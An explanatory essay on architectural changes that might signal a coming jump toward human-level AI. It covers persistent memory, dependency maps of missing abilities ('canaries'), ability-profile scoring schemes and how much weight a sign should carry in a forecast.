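# Architectural Signs of a Jump Toward Human-Level AI, and How to Recognise Them

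## What an architectural sign is and what would count as a jump

Human-level AI is AI that matches a typical educated adult across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how close it is, and some look for early signs of it in how engineers build AI systems. An architectural sign is a change in a system's parts, or in how they interact, that an observer takes as evidence about what the system will soon be able to do. One example is a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. A record score on a mathematics exam is not an architectural sign, because it could come from a new design, more training or more computing time per question.

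Most of the signs researchers discuss are proposed fixes for gaps in current systems, so it helps to know how a current language model works.

### Weights, context window and harness

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. In training, the network predicts how a piece of text continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using narrower material, such as example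 answers, or rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass automated checks. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer, which dates from 2017.

A model's weights stay fixed after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, gives the example that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Developers can train the model further and release an updated version, but they do this separately, in large batches, on data they have chosen. Keeping the weights fixed has benefits, since hostile users could teach a model to be racist if every chat altered its weights.

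A model can use only its weights and its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. A transformer relates every token in the window to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall material less accurately as the window fills, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others.

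Something like learning happens within a model's context window. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes drafting essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote one and pasted in his version, its next suggestions improved. He adds that all of this improvement was gone by the end of the session.

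The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and determines what enters its context window. Trivedy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. When such a system works on a task, the harness places the instructions and the request in the window and runs the model. If the output calls for a web search, the harness carries out the search, adds the results to the window and runs the model again, repeating this cycle until the task is finished. When the window is nearly full, the harness can apply compaction, which replaces the long working history with a shorter summary. It can also save notes to a file and insert them later. The model can also take over some of this work. Anthropic's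 *Agent Harness Design* describes letting the model write code that filters tool results, so that only the code's output reaches the window.

A chatbot that seems to remember a returning user is usually relying on stored text that its harness has looked up. The model's weights stay fixed between conversations. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil try once, then sending them away and giving written instructions to the next.

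Five changes to this basic arrangement often come up as possible signs. Persistent memory keeps information from one session for use in later ones. Online learning changes the weights while the system is in use. A planning module compares possible courses of action before the system takes one, usually with the help of a world model, which predicts the results of an action. Latent reasoning passes intermediate results forward as the network's internal numbers instead of as written text. Tool use, with its supporting harness, lets a model act through other software, such as search engines and code interpreters.

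### Design, scores and the economy

Evidence about AI progress can come from how systems are designed, how they score on tests, or what they do in the economy, and these sources can support different conclusions.

Scores are the most familiar kind of evidence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded models on ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, worth ten points each, with 100 representing a highly proficient, well-educated adult. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means human-level AI or something close to it.) GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A total score can hide a zero like that, and so can a workaround. With a large enough context window, for example, a model can take in an entire codebase at once and appear to have learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect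 this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Anyone who knew the models' design would have known without a test that they couldn't store new long-term memories.

Economic evidence, such as revenue, adoption and jobs, depends on more than the model. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can earn billions.

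Design evidence might come earliest because somebody has to build a part before anybody can test a system that contains it, and customers come later still. The transformer appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT, the first commercial success built on it, in 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. New ideas also often take little computation to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could still have emerged if developers had been limited to eight high-end chips, or to the total computation used for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. So a part may well turn up in a modest experiment years before a leading system contains it.

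Observers can't safely count on five years' notice next time. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the delay between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and the large computing clusters now exist, so a company could apply a new design at full size soon after finding it. The design may also stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are made, particularly those that companies use only internally. Some progress also involves no new architectural part. The same report finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

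Even when a design is public, its importance can be hard to judge because small experiments can understate its advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with small LSTMs, an older kind of network that transformers displaced, and measured how much more computation the LSTMs needed to reach the same prediction error. They needed about 8 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage of an early-style transformer was roughly 350 times. This estimate should be treated with caution because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights. But if the pattern is even roughly right, the most important design change of its period looked like a moderate improvement at the sizes where researchers first test ideas.

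### A jump is not the same as human level

A capability jump is an improvement clearly larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. It does not have to reach human level. For example, the total score reported by Hendrycks and colleagues rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, over two years or more, or about one point a month. If a new kind of memory raised GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to the full ten points within a month, that would be a jump on almost any reading, although two models are limited evidence of a trend. The total would then be 67, still about a third below an educated adult's score.

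AI could also reach human level without a jump. Astral Codex Ten argues that new designs have mattered in the past because they let progress continue after an older design stopped improving. On that view, the next design will take over where language models stall and improve at about the same pace. An observer would see a real architectural sign but no change in the trend, possibly all the way to human level.

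Patel expects a sharper change, with a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI systems once they can learn on the job, partly because copies of one system could pool what each had learned in a different job. But his claim is about value, and the economic return could jump while test scores rose steadily if a small gain in reliability made a system employable. He also expects a broken early version to come out first, with plenty of warning before the full version. Establishing that a trend has really shifted is a separate measurement problem.

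### Necessary, sufficient and accompanying parts

A part of an architecture is necessary for human-level AI if no system can reach that level without it, and sufficient if adding it is enough to reach that level. Other parts only accompany progress. They appear in better systems, but those systems would be about as good without them.

Patel treats learning on the job as necessary, and argues in a later essay (Patel, 2025) that either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way or AGI is not imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by definition, since a system with 90 points and no memory storage would still suffer from what they call a form of amnesia. Neither argument is enough to identify an architectural sign, because both treat an ability as necessary, and an ability may have more than one possible mechanism. A system might retain new information by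 changing its weights or by keeping very good notes, though whether notes can ever be good enough is disputed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If he is right, a system could gain the necessary ability without a new architectural part.

Sufficiency is harder to defend, and it depends heavily on what else the system has. For decades, researchers have built small systems that learn continually, without producing anything like human-level AI. Patel's suggestion that an AI capable of online learning might quickly become superintelligent makes sense only if the learning is added to a model that already knows and can do a great deal.

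Gundlach and colleagues found good examples of parts that accompany progress when they removed or swapped one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the effect on efficiency. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost none. Someone tracking such refinements would have seen them spread through better and better models but learned very little about why the models were better.

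### How far a sign should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio expresses how informative a sign is. It is the probability of seeing the sign if a jump is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if a jump is not near. To use it, turn the initial probability into odds and multiply:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that a jump is near, which is odds of 1 to 9. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Counting 100 imaginary situations gives the same result. A jump is near in 10 of them, and the sign appears in 6 of those 10 (60%) and in 18 of the other 90 (20%). A jump is therefore near in 6 of the 24 situations where the sign appears, which is 25%.

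| | Jump near | Jump not near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Sign appears | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Sign does not appear | 4 | 72 | 76 |

Of the 24 situations with the sign, 6 come before a jump, or 25%. A jump is still improbable when the sign is present, even though the sign is three times as likely before a jump as otherwise, because most situations don't come before a jump. When the sign is absent, the probability of a jump falls to 4 out of 76, or about 5%, which is half the starting figure.

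If the ratio is 1, the probability stays at 10%, however striking the sign. For example, a company might give a polished demonstration of a chatbot that recalls a conversation from last year. If companies would give such demonstrations just as often whether or not a jump was near, this one should not change anyone's forecast.

The ratio also shows why a necessary part can be a poor sign. If a jump cannot happen without some part, and outsiders would be able to see that part, then its absence rules out a jump for now. Secrecy weakens this inference, since a part may exist without anyone outside a company having seen it. The part's presence, however, may be only weak evidence of a jump. Suppose it appears in all 10 of the situations before a jump and in 45 of the other 90. The ratio is 2, and the probability rises only from 10% to 18%. If it appears in all 90, the ratio is 1 and the probability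 does not change. Tool use may already be such a part. Human-level work on a computer could hardly be done without it, but so many systems have it that one more example adds almost no evidence.

Nobody knows the real ratios. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmark discoveries leading to current language models has six entries in about seventy years, far too few to estimate a frequency, so any ratio an observer uses is a judgement. Multiplying the ratios for several signs also risks counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would raise a 10% probability to 50%. But if persistent memory and better tool use arrive together in a single new harness, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, and the probability should be nearer 25%.

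## How researchers choose which signs to watch

Nobody can calculate likelihood ratios for architectural signs, so researchers need another way to choose which ones to watch. Two approaches are detailed enough for others to repeat. In one, experts list what AI still cannot do and map which missing abilities depend on which others. In the other, evaluators test AI systems on the abilities that psychologists measure in people and look for the lowest scores. Both approaches identify missing abilities, but an observer still has to work out what new architectural component might supply them.

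### Asking experts what is missing

In 2019 and early 2020, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science. The rest were philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive psychologists, computational neuroscientists and one engineer. Cremer asked them all to consider the same target, a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities that economically relevant work requires. No such tests existed for algorithms, so each expert could decide which abilities mattered.

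She fitted her questions to what each person knew. She did not require philosophers to discuss adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network) or machine-learning researchers to discuss child development. She asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

The experts Cremer interviewed named 40 limitations of deep learning, ranging from adversarial attacks to the lack of conscious perception. Some overlap, partly because she kept each expert's own terms. She chose her interviewees for variety, so the list can't be used to judge how common each worry was in the field. It describes deep learning as experts saw it just before GPT-3, and much of it now looks dated.

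Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions. She found five:

- Abstraction: whether neural networks form abstract concepts effectively.
- Generalisation: whether their success on new examples is a reason for optimism.
- Causal models: whether a system needs a compact model of causes and effects, and whether deep learning can build one.
- Emergence of planning: whether training in a complex enough environment will produce long-term planning without further help.
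- Intervention: whether a system has to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support that.

Which architectural signs researchers choose to watch depends on how they think AI progresses. Some optimists thought that new skills such as planning might emerge from larger networks, more data and more computation. If they are right, a system could become a good planner without a planning module, and an observer waiting for that module would miss the change. Pessimists tended to think that such skills needed new ideas, in which case it is reasonable to watch for a new component.

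### From limitations to canaries

A list of 40 limitations is too long to watch and has no order of importance. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed shortening it by picking out "canaries", which are milestones that many later milestones depend on. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Cremer and Whittlestone propose a procedure with three steps. First, experts turn each limitation into a milestone, so that "networks cannot learn continually" becomes "a system learns continually". Second, they draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B, though a group can adopt the stricter meaning that B is impossible without A. The experts can either draw separate maps and merge them in a guided discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree. Third, the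 group picks the milestones to watch, called canaries. A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only route to something important.

The method assumes that abilities arrive in some sequence, with a few early ones leading to many later ones. Cremer and Whittlestone give an example from AI, where networks with many layers and the method of adjusting weights in small steps arguably paved the way for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone who had recognised the importance of those two techniques early would have had warning of progress in all three fields. But this is a single example chosen with hindsight, and it doesn't show that anyone could have identified the links between abilities in advance.

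To try out the method, they used the limitations from Cremer's interviews to map milestones on the way to human-level AI. They identified three candidate canaries from the map.

One sign is a kind of internal representation that allows variable binding, which means attaching particular items to particular roles. "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Anna" contain the same words, and a system can tell them apart only if it tracks which name fills which role. Cremer and Whittlestone suppose that such representations, which also keep an input's features separate, underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

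Flexible memory is itself a canary on their map. They define it as the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, and they expect it to make possible continual learning, learning from changing data, and revising old interpretations when new information arrives. The remaining canary is positing unobservables, which means using concepts that correspond to nothing visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They suppose this ability depends on handling abstract concepts and supports reasoning about causes.

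The 25 experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows "alone", so these three are not the experts' joint conclusion. The two researchers call the map far from definitive and say that the method's value lies in group deliberation, which this trial left out.

The three canaries also differ in how easily an outsider could spot them. A company that gave its system a new kind of memory would probably advertise it. Variable binding is a property of the numbers inside a network, so users would have to infer it from the system's behaviour, which might improve gradually without an announcement or a new component.

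### How one arrow can change the canary

A small example shows how much depends on the arrows. Suppose a map contains five milestones: binding representations, mathematical reasoning, flexible memory, continual learning, and the revision of old interpretations. The experts draw three arrows:

- binding representations → mathematical reasoning
- flexible memory → continual learning
- flexible memory → revision of old interpretations

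Flexible memory has two outgoing arrows, binding representations have one, and the other milestones have none. Flexible memory is the canary.

Now one expert persuades the others to add an arrow from binding representations to flexible memory. (All four arrows are among those that Cremer and Whittlestone propose, but a group could easily overlook or reject any of them.)

| Milestone | Outgoing arrows, before | Outgoing arrows, after | Milestones further along, before | Milestones further along, after |
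|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding representations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Flexible memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continual learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revision of old interpretations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the group only counts arrows, the two leading milestones now tie. If it also follows the arrows to the end, it finds that the other four milestones all come after binding representations. Read strictly, the arrows mean that none of the four can happen without binding representations, which are therefore now the bottleneck for the whole map and the better canary. An observer using the first map would wait for a new memory system, while one using the second would want to be alert sooner, and might doubt that a product with an impressive memory had reached the memory milestone if it still confused Anna with Ben.

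The two maps differ even though nothing about AI has changed. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that unforeseen connections can turn other milestones into canaries, and that a poorly understood milestone will probably turn out to be several. Flexible memory may already be such a case. A harness that saves notes and looks them up can store and reuse information, but it may keep supplying an old note after the facts have changed. We can't tell from the map whether that system has reached the milestone until somebody specifies a test.

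The map has no timetable either. Cremer and Whittlestone say that a canary might lead to very rapid progress on the milestones after it, leaving little time to react. They also think missing a major change is worse than watching a few milestones that turn out not to matter, so they lean towards a low threshold for what counts as a canary. That seems sensible for a government deciding what to monitor. It is less helpful to a forecaster, because if more milestones count as warnings, warnings will appear more often when no jump is near, and a typical one will have a lower likelihood ratio. Nobody knows how well such maps predict progress. The only way to find out, as Cremer and Whittlestone say, is to make some and compare them with what happens.

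### Profiles of strengths and weaknesses

Testing existing systems avoids some of this guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues allot ten points to each of ten abilities, which they take from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence. Psychologists built that theory from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

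| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

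Of the three abilities that did not improve between the two models, only memory storage stayed at zero. Its tests use tasks that most adults do without effort, such as naming someone they met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week.

A user might not notice a gap this large, because a system can use a strength to cover a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". One example is relying on a long context window in place of memory. Another is retrieval, in which the harness looks facts up on the web or in a database. Retrieval makes up for a model's tendency to invent facts, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four points for avoiding this. But Hendrycks and colleagues say retrieval hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably reach the knowledge already in its weights, and it has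 no store of its own experiences that it can update. Retrieval can work on private documents too, but the researchers don't regard looking up facts in a database as a substitute for learning from experience.

People who accept this argument will discount much of the apparent progress on memory, while those who think good enough notes amount to memory will see that progress as closing the gap. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, because the people who designed the tests had to take a position on it before they could grade anything.

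A low score doesn't by itself call for a new architecture. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary by one of the scheme's designers and an editorial collaborator, labels each gap by the size of the advance needed to close it. The three labels are ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the transformer. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will close nearly every gap. On a subset of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The exception is memory storage, which they expect to need a standard breakthrough, perhaps lasting changes to the weights.

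This extra step turns a profile into a list of architectural signs, and it relies on judgement. The spatial scores at least give researchers a trend to extend, but both memory storage scores are zero, which doesn't show how hard the problem is. Khoja, who gives the commentary's forecast in his own name, puts the chance of a public model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A system with no memory storage can't score above 90, so his forecast is partly a prediction that somebody will solve most of that problem.

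### What an average hides

If GPT-5 had scored 5 out of 10 for memory storage, with its other scores unchanged, its total would have risen from 57 to 62. Raising only its speed score from 3 to 8 would have produced the same increase, although starting to remember its work seems a much bigger change for a system than being able to move a mouse pointer faster.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a way of combining the scores that penalises imbalance. With each ability on a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is

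M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root), and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. For a system with only two abilities, at 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18.

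Fourati's overall measure is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (one point above the published total) to 24. A zero score would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

Applying the formula to the published GPT-5 scores, and to three altered versions of them, gives these results:

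| Measure | GPT-5 as scored | Memory storage at 0.1 out of 10 | Memory storage at 5 out of 10 | Speed at 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57 | 57.1 | 62 | 62 |
| Geometric mean | 15 | 39 | 57 | 17 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 53 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 23 | 36 | 57 | 26 |

Five points of memory add 34 to Fourati's measure, while five points of speed add 3, even though both raise the average equally. A new part that gave GPT-5 a moderate long-term memory would raise this measure more than any other change to a single score. Fourati ran a similar simulation, with memory storage at 30%, and also found a large rise.

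In the column for 0.1, a system that can remember almost nothing scores 13 points higher than one that can remember nothing, which is a reason for caution. The first crude memory to register on the tests would look like a capability jump on this measure, even if no user could tell the difference. The score also depends on the size of the tiny number. If it were ten times smaller, the geometric mean for GPT-5 as scored would be 12 instead of 15.

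The results also depend on how finely the designers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, the skill of working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati combined the parts of the reasoning score with a weighted geometric mean, the score fell to 19%. Fourati takes this to mean that even 24 is too high. It could equally mean that almost any system will have a zero somewhere if the categories are small enough.

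Fourati argues that imbalance is damaging because human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and because the weakest component often limits a complex system. The argument has some merit, but the formula may overstate the damage. GPT-5 was a useful product with no memory storage, partly because of the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues distrust. Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 than to its 58. This is weak support, because percentages from unrelated tests have no common scale. It is probably safest to report the whole profile beside any single score, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for their own total.

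### Comparing systems with real people

Neither scheme shows how a sample of adults would do on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, centres on comparing AI systems with such a sample. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

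Their protocol begins with a large set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one faculty as far as possible, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no system can have trained on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the evaluators work out what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. If it does better than 600 of 1,000 people on reasoning, it is at the 60th percentile for reasoning.

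Burnell and colleagues compare each of the ten results with the human median instead of averaging them. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, whatever its other scores, and would probably struggle with some real tasks. If it is above the median on all ten, it does at least as well as half of the sample on every faculty. This approach prevents high scores from hiding a zero, without using Fourati's formula, and comes close to the idea of a typical educated adult.

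The framework also differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues in a way that affects any search for architectural signs. Burnell and colleagues aim to measure what a system can do and ignore how it does it. They would test the complete system, including any built-in tools and modules, because companies often don't disclose the components and it may not be possible to separate them. A chatbot that passed a memory test by reading its own notes could therefore get credit for memory. They admit that this approach can measure the wrong ability. If a system answers history questions by searching the internet, the test measures searching and not memory, so they want evaluators to consider each test separately and to give the human participants the same tools.

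A jump in such a profile would show that the system had improved, but not why. The cause might be a new kind of memory, a better harness or simply a larger model. To find out, researchers would have to compare versions of the system with and without the new part.

So far there are no such profiles of real systems. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their framework with three hypothetical ones, and say that existing tests leave large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered outsiders $200,000 in prizes to design tests for those four abilities and for executive functions. In August 2026 the website for the older scheme, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The scheme's zero for memory storage therefore describes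 a model from August 2025, and may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

A profile might show that a system is equally weak at memory and vision, but not which of the two, if improved, would make more other abilities possible. The dependency map tries to answer that question. Memory is important in both approaches, as a canary for Cremer and Whittlestone and as the lowest score for Hendrycks and colleagues. That agreement is mildly encouraging, but it isn't two independent pieces of evidence, because both approaches compare machines with human minds and would miss a route to human-level performance that doesn't resemble human cognition.

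### Watching for achievements instead

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, also described warning signs as canaries in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He chose them more simply, without a map or a test battery. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarises his list: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test. Etzioni thought a warning from the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, would come too late.

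A clear advantage of his list is that most people could tell whether a car was driving itself much more easily than whether a system has flexible memory.

Self-driving cars and AI doctors would sit at the far end of a dependency map because they depend on many other abilities and few abilities depend on them. By the time they arrive, the abilities behind them have existed for a while. They could also arrive for reasons that have little to do with general ability. A company might get a car to drive itself using detailed maps, extra sensors and years of work on unusual road situations, with software that still can't do anything else. In that case, the achievement's likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

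The limited Turing tests have a different weakness, a format so narrow that developers can improve the score without improving much else. One such test uses Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know that "it" is the trophy. A LessWrong commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* argued that human-level accuracy on these sentences would be much less impressive than passing a conversation with an expert who knew how to trip up machines.

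AI that formulates its own learning problems is the item on Etzioni's list that most resembles a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense. In ordinary machine learning, a person decides what a system should learn, which data it should learn from and what counts as success. A system that could make those decisions well might acquire many other abilities, so a map would probably show many arrows leading out of this item. The list also gives observers the least help with this item, because a system could take over some of these decisions and leave the rest to people, and Etzioni doesn't specify in his heading how many would be enough.

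## Persistent memory

Persistent memory is an obvious sign to watch because flexible memory was a canary on Cremer and Whittlestone's map, and long-term memory storage was GPT-5's only zero on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is hard to interpret, though, because systems have had some of it for years. *CLIN* (2023), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, described an agent (a system that works on a task by taking actions and observing the results) that kept a memory of its earlier attempts at tasks in a virtual world called ScienceWorld. On repeated attempts it outscored an earlier agent, Reflexion, by 23 points without any change to its weights, but no jump to human-level AI followed. The presence of a memory is therefore weak evidence, and it matters more what the system keeps and whether its work improves as a result.

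### Four ways to remember with fixed weights

A task in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. During an early question, it discovers that the electronics table lists prices in cents, while the other product groups use dollars. It needs that fact again many questions later.

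The simplest way to remember is to keep the full history. The harness leaves every question, query, result and piece of feedback in the context window, and the model can draw on all of it at each step, which researchers call in-context learning. The fact about cents stays in the window word for word, together with the query that revealed it. Nothing is lost until the window is full, although recall gets worse before then. The model has to pick out what matters from the raw record every time.

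With compaction, a summary replaces the history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* contrasts this with truncation, which cuts off old text. The fact about cents now survives only if the summary includes it, and the model has to write the summary without knowing the next question. Details it leaves out are lost unless the harness saved the original elsewhere. After several rounds of compaction, the agent is working from a summary of a summary.

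A notes file gives the model more control because the model chooses what to write down, such as "electronics prices in cents, others in dollars", and reads it back later. In the version that Asawa and colleagues tested, the model revises its notes at every turn, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next step. Notes are short and easy for a person to check, but they usually leave out the observations behind them. If a price looks odd later, the agent has its old conclusion but not the evidence for it.

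In retrieval, software extracts short memories from the agent's work, saves them in a store outside the context window, and looks up the few that seem most relevant to each new step. Mem0, one such system, returned the ten most relevant memories in the tests by Asawa and colleagues. The store can grow far larger than any context window, but the lookup can miss a memory the agent needs. For example, a question about the most expensive headphones might not retrieve a note about units of currency.

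Many products combine these methods, and some also store experience in the weights, which is a form of online learning. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports results for full-history reading, retrieval and gradually built memory separately, because they are different kinds of remembering. In its main test, a system receives sessions in order and must decide, as each one arrives, whether to replace an old memory with the new evidence, leave the old memory unchanged, or keep both.

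The database task requires that kind of decision. After question 20, the electronics table gains a second price column with updated prices, while the old column stays. An agent that relies on its memory of the old column, however accurate, will then confidently give wrong answers.

### What a long history costs

Keeping everything takes a lot of computer memory. When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then uses their values. The chips store the keys and values because recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful.

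Meta published the design of Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, so anyone can work out the size of this store. The model has 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and each key or value contains 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. One token therefore takes

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens would take about 328 GB. (Meta did not build this model for windows that long, so this is only what the design would need.) The model's 70 billion weights take about 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so the history would occupy more than twice as much memory as the model itself. One copy of the weights can also serve many users at once, while each user's history needs its own space. Notes of 2,000 tokens would take about 0.66 GB.

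Llama 3 70B shares keys and values among the 64 parallel comparisons in each layer, which makes the store eight times smaller than if each comparison had its own. Newer designs save more. DeepSeek-V3 keeps a single compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers and works out the keys and values from that. At 2 bytes per number, this takes about 0.07 MB per token, or 70 GB for a million tokens. Other designs let most layers see only recent text. If 60 of Llama's 80 layers kept only the latest 4,000 tokens, a million tokens would take about 83 GB. Storing each number in 1 byte instead of 2 would halve any of these figures, but the numbers would be stored less precisely.

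These savings can weaken the memory. A layer limited to the latest 4,000 tokens can't look up an exact figure from last week, so the model has to rely on its other layers for that. An agent that processed a million tokens a day would fill even a two-million-token window in two days. Researchers disagree about whether longer windows could make other kinds of memory unnecessary, but with today's windows, a system that works for weeks has to summarise, take notes or retrieve stored information.

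### Why memory might bring a jump

Part of the argument for a jump is that skills build on each other. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of long-running AI systems, argues that the decisive step is to combine a persistent workspace with reusable skills. The workspace consists of files, programs and accounts that remain between sessions. A skill is a saved procedure for a task, including the checks to make and what to do when a step fails. Once an agent has worked out how to run a company's test software, it can save the procedure and use it inside a more complicated one. Skills written as text are also easy to copy, so one agent's discovery could help thousands of others, much as Patel expects for systems that learn on the job.

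*Position* (2026) makes a related case for modular memory, on the grounds that agents must keep accumulating knowledge without using ever more computation.

Better memory might also make long projects possible quite suddenly. Suppose a project has 50 points at which the agent needs something it learned earlier, and a single failure ruins the project. If the agent's memory works 98% of the time, it completes 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of such projects. If its memory works 99.5% of the time, it completes about 78%. The improvement would look trivial on a test of recall, but it would more than double the number of finished projects. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so the effect would probably be less dramatic.

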